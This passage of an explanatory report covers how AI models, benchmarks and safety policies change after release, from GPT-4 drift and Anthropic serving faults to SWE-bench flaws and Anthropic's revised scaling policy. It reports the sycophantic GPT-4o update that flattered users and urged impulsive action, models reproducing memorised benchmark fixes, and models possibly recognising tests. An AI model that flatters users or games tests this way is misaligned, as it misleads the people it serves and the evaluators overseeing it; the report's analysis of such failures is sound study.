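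However, all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In their view, both versions were equally bad at the task, and only the default answer had changed.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers in a revised version of their paper. The table compares GPT-4's results with those of three simple rules. The last rule labels a number composite if it ends in an even digit or a five, and prime otherwise.

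| Method | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 50% |
| Look only at the last digit | 100% | about 84% |

About two thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested end in an even digit or a five, so looking at the last digit works as well as GPT-4 did in March. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which probably explains why the March version did so much worse on the numbers they tested. Chen and colleagues checked eight of its answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the model listed the possible divisors without dividing by them.

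GPT-4's behaviour had still changed a great deal. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its answers averaged 638 characters in March and about four in June. The instruction raised accuracy on the mixed set from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability from its behaviour, which suppliers regularly adjust through fine-tuning, a cheaper round of training after the main one. They concede that the distinction does little to help a customer whose prompts have stopped working. For example, the study's programming test counted an answer as a failure if the model added text around the code, even if the code was correct. A program that runs the answer directly will crash on the extra text, though a person can ignore it.

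A customer who designs a repeated test can avoid these problems by including every kind of correct answer in known proportions and reporting the results for each kind separately. The test also needs hard cases and a simple rule to compare the model against, to show how much skill a score represents. Scoring correctness and format separately shows whether the customer needs a better model or only a new prompt.

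### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI released five major updates to its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT within a year, all under the same name. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

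Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests on prepared questions covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compared a small group using the new version with users of the old one, users seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it.

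OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than a few testers' negative impressions. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

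None of the tests measured sycophancy, so stricter pass marks would not have helped. The user trial was also a poor check on the training, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had introduced as a training signal. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model then scores better in the trial. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had not made avoiding it a condition for release.

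OpenAI then made its release standard stricter. It added sycophancy tests and said that hallucination (invented information), deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a launch, as severe safety risks already could. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. That rule would probably have stopped the April update if the company had taken the testers' concerns seriously. But OpenAI's account gives no figure for how much sycophancy would block a release, so outsiders cannot check whether later updates meet the new standard.

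### Three faults at Anthropic

A supplier can also make a model worse without retraining it. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Anthropic does not change the weights of a released Claude model without changing its version number. But a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software lowered the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

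Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August, the company sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread its traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
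- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into machine instructions. The system sometimes discarded the most likely word. An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had solved the underlying problem.

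Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix on its own platforms on 16 September. It rolled back the other two changes between 2 and 12 September, although it could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each person sends so many. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the errors clustered, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some users therefore had serious trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

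Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and each test uses 1,000 new questions, giving a margin of error of about two points. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and all of those answers were wrong, the expected score would fall only to 89.3%. If 16% were misrouted and accuracy on those fell to 80%, the expected score would be 88.4%. Both scores are within the margin of error.

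Privacy rules slowed the investigation too, because they limit when engineers can read users' conversations. Reports of poor answers increased on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect them to the routine change it had made that day.

Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release. This check is easy to run and needs no correct answers to compare against, but it finds only one kind of fault.

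### More incidents in 2026

The next major failure at Anthropic was in the software around the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Start | End | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | Faster but less capable answers |
| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the clearing at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
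| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | A 3% drop on one set of coding tests |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately and told users about it in the program. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality but much shorter waits. The company and its customers disagreed about whether quality or speed mattered more.

The instruction to be brief is more worrying, because it had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed the instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests. The company had promised in 2025 to monitor its servers, but that might not have revealed any of these problems, since customers who called the models directly were unaffected. Many employees were also using a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes Claude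 Code's instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

Users' own records can help show whether a chatbot has changed after release. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo found a shift in Claude's behaviour after analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model uses other software. Such records show how a model behaved in real work, but the work may also have changed from month to month.

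OpenAI's models had similar faults. OpenAI spent about 32 hours in May investigating and resolving reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users, according to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026). In August, GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently gave incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced another investigation on 27 October.

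Also in August, ChatGPT users discovered that a different model was answering some of their requests. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a user on OpenAI's forum posted the technical record of a request for GPT-5.6 that the system had passed to GPT-5.5-mini without notice. Another user's post, *August 26 Update*, reports second-hand that OpenAI acknowledged a fault affecting about 3% of requests in its Pro and Thinking modes and said the fault had been fixed.

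Some of these switches were deliberate. In the forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), OpenAI's team wrote that it may temporarily limit access to certain models because of activity on an account, even for paying subscribers, and declined to give details. A customer who gets weaker answers may therefore be unable to tell whether a fault or a policy caused them.

### Pinning a version

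Customers who reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it requests, can often ask for a particular dated version. This practice, called pinning, prevents only some of the changes described above.

| What changes | Example | Does pinning prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | GPT-4 between March and June 2023 | Yes, until the supplier retires the version |
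| Instructions or settings in the supplier's app | Claude Code in 2026 | No, but calling the model directly avoids it |
| Routing | Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 | No |
| Serving software | Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025 | No |

A chatbot can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*). In May it changed the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant, the fast version, in both ChatGPT and the API (Thurrott, *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*), and another upgrade followed in June (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's free GPT-5.5 model makes ChatGPT better at understanding context*). OpenAI announced these changes, but a customer whose test report recorded only "GPT-5.5 Instant" could not have told which version had been tested. OpenAI's own figures have the same problem. In its system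 card for GPT-5.6, a document describing the model's tests, the company warns that scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ from those it published before.

Pinning a version also only postpones the change. Jin (2026) reports in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* that OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT for 14 October, less than six months after its release. A customer who stays on an old version until the last day has to handle several updates at once, possibly with little time to test them.

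### Private regression tests

A regression test repeats the same checks to find out whether a change has made anything worse. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) advise companies to run such tests on their prompts continuously, not only before their own releases, because suppliers update models on their own schedule. They also warn that one passing run is weak evidence, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Strong results on public benchmarks do not show that a model suits a particular business.

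The insurer could keep a set of 500 emails whose categories its staff have agreed on, and send the emails to the model every night. Simple code can check whether each answer names a valid category and whether that category is the right one. Suppliers are less likely to train on the emails if the insurer keeps them private, although it still has to send them to the supplier to run the test.

Continuous regression testing can miss silent deterioration, as it did when Anthropic's harmful instruction passed weeks of such tests. Badagi and colleagues therefore overstate its reliability when they call it "the only reliable defence". A fixed test set also becomes outdated. If a flood brings in a new kind of claim, tests built from last year's emails will not measure how well the model handles it.

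Regulated companies have another reason to run these tests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability under change as one of six risk categories for products that contain a language model. A supplier's update can alter a validated product without changing its code, and a large enough shift may require the company to re-assess the product or notify a regulator. Zhou recommends a set of standard questions with known answers and a dashboard to track the results over time.

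### Replaying requests and comparing versions

Replaying recent requests prevents test cases from becoming outdated. The insurer could take last week's emails, remove personal details and send them to a new version before adopting it. But it would have no correct answers to compare the results with until staff read the emails, and removing details may make some emails easier or harder to sort. Conversations are harder to replay than single requests, because a customer who writes "I'll take the second option" is responding to what the old version said. If the model can issue refunds or send letters, the insurer also has to disconnect those functions during the test.

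Sending the same requests to both versions gives more precise results than testing each on different requests. Suppose the old version sorts 480 of 500 emails correctly and the new one sorts 465. Only the old version is right on 20 of the emails, and only the new one is right on five. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 250 comparisons. With separate samples of emails, the same two scores would be weaker evidence, because equally good versions would differ by at least that much about once in 25 comparisons. Staff can also read the 20 emails and may find, for example, that the new version mishandles most complaints about delayed payments.

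A developer's post titled *Regression* reports that some of the company's opening messages contained the same reply twice, so the developer ran identical prompts and code 30 times on each of several models. Only GPT-5.5 had the problem, which affected about 12% of opening messages in real use. Thirty runs have a 98% chance of revealing a fault that common, but they would miss a fault affecting 1% of messages about three quarters of the time. The bills also confirmed the fault, because doubled replies used more tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge. A sudden change in average reply length is therefore a useful warning sign and is easy to monitor.

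Side-by-side comparison requires the old version to be available, so customers should save its answers before the supplier retires it. Saved answers do not help with routing or server faults that appear later in the new version. Comparing each version only with the one before it can also let quality decline in small steps, as with the medical software that Feng and colleagues simulated.

### Using another model as the judge

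Code can check a category or a total, but it cannot easily check whether a letter to a bereaved customer is accurate and kind. Many companies ask another language model to score such answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to read them all. The scoring model can make mistakes, and may reward the same agreeable tone that users liked in GPT-4o.

A hosted judge can also change without notice. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are good, and the judge rejects every bad answer but also 5% of the good ones. The measured pass rate is 85.5%. If an update makes the judge reject 9% of good answers, the pass rate falls to 81.9%, although the chatbot has not changed. An update that made the judge more lenient could hide a real decline.

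To detect this, the customer can keep a few hundred old answers that people have graded and have the judge score them again before each test. Since the answers are the same, any change in the scores means the judge has changed. People still need to grade some new answers from time to time, since the judge may be reliable on the old ones but miss a kind of mistake that only a newer model makes.

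## Language-model benchmarks that are revised while in use

Companies usually use public benchmarks to choose which language models to test on their own private questions. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models from different suppliers. Models are easiest to compare when the questions stay fixed, but fixed questions gradually stop being informative.

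Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose quickly after its release. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the exam because models already scored above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Scale AI describes the 2,500-question exam as the last academic exam of its kind that AI should need. Phan, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) that the best model scored 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools. Tool use may explain some of the gain. The exam had also changed, because its makers had removed questions whose answers were easy to find by web search and replaced some of them.

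The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest on it, at 68%, in independent testing by Artificial Analysis (2026). Comparing 74.2% on the old exam with 68% on the new one does not show which model is better.

### How a fixed benchmark loses value

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index for this reason. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues in which close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separated the leading models.

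A stricter scoring rule can sometimes make easy questions useful again. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google wrote 544 simple prompts in families of four. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four prompts in a family.

Questions can also leak into a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are freely available. A model that reproduces a memorized answer gets the same score as one that derives it.

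Developers can tune a model to a test without seeing the questions, by keeping whatever changes raise the score. Some also train their models more heavily than others on the type of task in the test. Koyejo notes that this distorts comparisons between suppliers, even though it isn't cheating.

Some benchmark questions are faulty. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 90%, and a model that scores 95% has probably learned some of the key's mistakes.

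### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. A model is given the bug report and the code, and its fix counts only if it passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of the problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

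OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

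The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to build.

These 82 problems make up 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. The true ceiling could be lower because the audit did not cover 362 of the problems, though these are less likely to be unsolvable, since o3 solved them consistently.

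A model can still pass a flawed test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from a later release of the software, which the tests required but the bug report did not. OpenAI then used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI did not estimate how much this had inflated their scores.

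The company now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same kind of questioning found leaks there too, but they were rarer and less serious.

### New questions, hidden questions and repairs

One way to avoid testing models on leaked questions is to keep adding new ones. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can restrict a test to problems newer than the model's training data. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as maths competitions and news articles.

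Revising a benchmark creates the same problem as changing the American school tests did, because a rise in scores may come from easier questions. If a model scores 60% on the spring questions and its successor scores 66% on the autumn ones, the evaluator has to test the old model on the autumn questions too to compare the two models, which is possible only if the supplier still offers the old one.

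Hiding the questions keeps them out of training data for longer and lets the test stay the same. Private questions or answers now account for 60% of the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the private tests, which do not include HLE-Diamond. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for the kind of flaws OpenAI's engineers found, so they have to trust whoever runs the test. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing about 20% of their prompts.

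Organisers can also remove questions that have become too easy, which changes both the scores and the gaps between them. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems. Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 problems in its second version and dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also have solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Dropping the easy problems would have widened the gap from 6 points to 11 without any change in the models.

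Something similar may have happened when Artificial Analysis revised its whole index in October 2026. The reported gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model, one whose weights are released for anyone to download, grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point figure relies on Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet out. The best models already downloadable were 26 points behind the leader. The old index may have understated a real difference, or the new one may give more weight to tasks that suit the leading closed models. A reader who saw only the two reported gaps might wrongly conclude that open-weight models had suddenly fallen behind.

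Terminal-Bench tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Its organisers treat the tasks like software that needs regular repairs. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* describes three kinds of update. If a change to a task does not meaningfully affect scores, the organisers reuse the old results. If only the marking has changed, they re-mark the saved answers. If the task itself has changed substantially, they run the models on it again.

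Suppose 40 models have each attempted 100 tasks three times, for a total of 12,000 attempts. An update changes the marking of 15 tasks and substantially alters five others. The organisers can reuse the 9,600 results from the unchanged tasks, re-mark the 1,800 saved answers to the 15 tasks, and run only 600 new attempts, on the five altered tasks. Before releasing a task, they check that a known solution passes, that doing nothing fails, and that a model told to cheat does not succeed.

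This method keeps most comparisons intact, but it cannot produce new attempts from a model its supplier has retired. Each score also needs the benchmark's version number. Artificial Analysis uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 and lists version 2.1 as a legacy test, so "70% on Terminal-Bench" could refer to quite different tasks.

### Linking different tests

Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as the tests have some questions in common. School examiners have long used this technique, known as test linking. It often relies on item response theory, which estimates the chance that a test-taker will answer a question correctly:

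P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. The slope, a, determines how quickly P rises as ability increases. The formula can be rearranged to calculate ability from a score:

θ = b + (1/a) × ln(P/(1 − P))

Suppose model A takes one test and model B takes another. Each test has 400 questions of its own and 100 that appear in both. A gets 70% of the shared questions right and B gets 85%. For simplicity, assume that a is 1 for every question, that the shared questions all have a difficulty of 0, and that the other questions within each test are equally difficult.

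A's ability is ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85, and B's is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If each model gets 60% of its own 400 questions right, B's questions must have been harder, because B is the more able model. Since ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, the difficulty of A's questions is 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, and that of B's is 1.73 − 0.41 = 1.33 (using unrounded figures).

| | Shared questions | A's own questions | B's own questions |
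|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 38% (predicted) |
| Model B | 85% | 78% (predicted) | 60% |

The predictions are rough because the link depends on only 100 shared questions. Allowing for chance in those answers, A's predicted score on B's questions could be from about 24% to 55%. More shared questions would narrow the range.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

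The research group Epoch AI uses the same formula to place hundreds of models on one scale, but it treats each benchmark as a single question. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the resulting index combines 41 benchmarks, linked through models tested on several of them. A model gets a higher score if it does well on harder benchmarks.

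Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a calculation that estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about a model's capability.

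Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on 11 November, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The table uses the formula to show what that five-point difference would mean on two of Epoch's benchmarks and on an imaginary harder one.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Expected score at 169 | Expected score at 174 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 87% | 91% |
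| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Imaginary harder benchmark | 171.5 | 0.21 | 37% | 63% |

ARC-AGI is saturated for these models, so a real difference in capability would barely show in their scores. An equally steep benchmark of the right difficulty would separate them by 26 points. Such an index therefore needs harder tests over time, and linking lets Epoch add them without starting a new scale.

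Epoch also revises its own calculations. In November it adopted a Bayesian method, which estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. For example, it estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Because Epoch published that figure, readers can tell the effect of the new method from a change in the models.

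Linking requires enough overlap. Anthropic has its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch AI*, too few results connect these benchmarks to the public data for Anthropic's scores to be directly comparable with Epoch's.

The single scale is also a simplification. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four separate abilities instead, because some tasks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and no single order of difficulty fits both. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ, so a rise from 169 to 174 is not necessarily the same amount of progress as one from 145 to 150.

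### When the shared questions have leaked

Leaked questions do more damage in a linked test than in an ordinary one. Suppose models A and B are equally able and would each get 70 of the 100 shared questions right, but B has memorised the answers to 15 of the 30 it would otherwise get wrong, so it scores 85.

The calculation now gives B an ability of 1.73 instead of 0.85. It also rates B's other 400 questions as harder than A's, although the two sets were equally difficult. If a third model, C, takes only B's 400 questions and scores 60%, the calculation will also give C 1.73, so the leak raises C's estimated ability even though C saw none of the leaked questions.

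Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a large effect of this kind in real data when using a similar scale to calculate how fast quality-adjusted AI prices were falling. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it changed the distances between models enough to shift the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the measured fall of 0.73.

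### Scores that fall while rankings hold

In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested image-recognition models on new test sets they had built for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. According to Koyejo, accuracy scores fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Koyejo describes the new photographs as harder, so the fall does not prove that developers had tuned their models to the original ones.

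A buyer who required 75% accuracy could have accepted a model that scored 76% on the old photographs but would have scored only 62% to 65% on the new ones. A buyer who chose the top-ranked model would probably have chosen the same one with either set. A fixed threshold on a public benchmark is therefore less reliable than a ranking, at least when the only change is a fresh set of similar questions.

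Newer work on language models only partly fits this pattern. Zhu's result does, but Koyejo cites research showing that rankings can also become unreliable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that rankings are distorted when some model families are trained more than others for the type of task in the test, and Wang and colleagues found that faulty tasks can change the order. The difference may arise because most of the ImageNet models had learned from the same photographs, whereas each language-model developer chooses its own training data and rarely discloses it.

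Rankings also depend on the choice of test. Six different models lead at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

Even a reliable ranking cannot show whether the best model is good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

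### The case for building a test once

In *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) propose fixed benchmarks instead of constantly revised ones. They want Latin American universities, public bodies and companies to publish benchmarks for local needs, each "built once, measured forever". Institutions would rerun the same test whenever a new model appeared, and companies would rerun it after every change to their own systems.

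The main argument for using each benchmark as long as possible is that good questions are scarce. A test of how well AI extracts information from Mexican health records needs a doctor who knows the right answers, an engineer, a statistician and someone to run the software, and few people have all these skills. Keeping the same test also keeps the results comparable. For a region with almost no tests of its own, an ageing benchmark would be much better than relying on suppliers' claims.

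Daniel and colleagues want the same public test to serve as both an independent audit and a target for developers, but these uses conflict. Under their proposal, companies would deliberately tune their systems to the test, using software that searches for changes that raise their score. A public body that later used that score to choose a supplier would learn little about how the system handles new cases. It could avoid this by keeping some questions hidden for its own audits.

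Although their slogan sounds rigid, Daniel and colleagues accept that benchmarks will need new versions as people come to understand a task better. They leave open how to prevent contamination, how often to rerun the tests, and who would maintain and pay for them.

### Rerunning a growing test cheaply

A test that keeps all its old questions and adds new ones allows comparison with earlier results, but it takes more computation to run each year. Prabhu, Udandarao and colleagues call such tests Lifelong Benchmarks in *Efficient Lifelong Model Evaluation in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2024). They built two for image recognition, with 1.69 million and 1.98 million images, and developed a method called Sort & Search to avoid running every model on every image.

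The method has four steps:

1. Record which images each earlier model classified correctly.
2. Sort the images from easiest to hardest, according to how many of those models got them right.
3. Test a new model on a small sample spread evenly across that order.
4. Find the cut-off that best separates its correct answers from its mistakes, and assume that it would get every easier image right and every harder one wrong.

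Suppose the sample has 12 images, and the new model gets images 1 to 4, 6 to 8 and 11 right. The best cut-off is after image 8, so the method predicts that the model would get the easiest two thirds of the full collection right. In this sample the method gives the correct total of eight, but it is wrong about images 5 and 11.

Prabhu and colleagues cut the computing time from 180 days to 5 hours on a single graphics processor by using about 2,000 images per model. They can also reverse the method to add new images, estimating how hard each one is by running 64 of the models on it instead of all 31,250.

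The savings come with errors that a larger sample cannot remove. With only 100 images per model, the method misjudged 15% to 17% of individual images. Testing more than about 1,000 images barely reduced the errors, because the same images are not difficult for every model.

Prabhu and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and language models could pose another problem. If no earlier model has solved a question, the method cannot compare its difficulty with that of other unsolved questions. The difficulty order is therefore least informative for a new model that outperforms all its predecessors. The method also suits broad comparisons better than regression tests, since an update that breaks a few easy questions violates its central assumption and could go undetected.

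## AI companies that revise their own safety thresholds

Frontier safety policies are documents in which the makers of the most capable AI models attach consequences to test results. A benchmark score alone has none, since a developer can release a model whatever it scores. Under such a policy, the company names abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe and describes the level at which each becomes dangerous. It then tests its models at intervals, and a model that reaches a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Better performance on these tests therefore means the developer has to do more, unlike in a hospital's test, where a good result lets the product go ahead.

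Anthropic published one of the first such policies in September 2023. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to run software that blocks dangerous requests, reward outsiders who find ways around it, and protect the model's weights from theft.

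Repeated testing is less informative if models recognise the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may do this more often than the company believes.

### Eight revisions in three years

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a "living document" and has revised it eight times. The first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

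| Version | When Anthropic assesses its models | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every three months | Anthropic pauses |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of smaller improvements | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model |
| February 2026 | In a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis of much more capable models | Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions, which depend on its rivals |

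Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing interval in 2024 because it had led teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. It also stopped naming the tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, it required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

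In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), replaced that commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other recommends what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone.

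Anthropic still makes two promises to delay. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will hold back until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with a competitor that cannot make that argument. A later revision added that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too, but did not commit it to doing so.

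Anthropic's recurring risk reports must cover the evidence about each danger, the safeguards in place, the risk that remains and why the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

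Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that was at least as good as all the participants in its reward programme combined at finding ways past its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of reward programmes that ran from April to September. The goal was demanding and the comparison used real results, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

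### Why Anthropic wanted flexibility

Anthropic's main reason for the February rewrite was competition. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

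The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They expected some readers to be upset about the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast". They noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But they acknowledged that the company was responsible for the impression that it had firmly promised to pause unilaterally.

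Readers still disagree about what Anthropic had promised. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quotes an earlier description of such policies, under which a company would delay a model "if needed" to get safeguards ready. The commenter concedes that the passage does not explicitly mention a unilateral pause, but finds it odd to read an exception into it for when other companies carry on.

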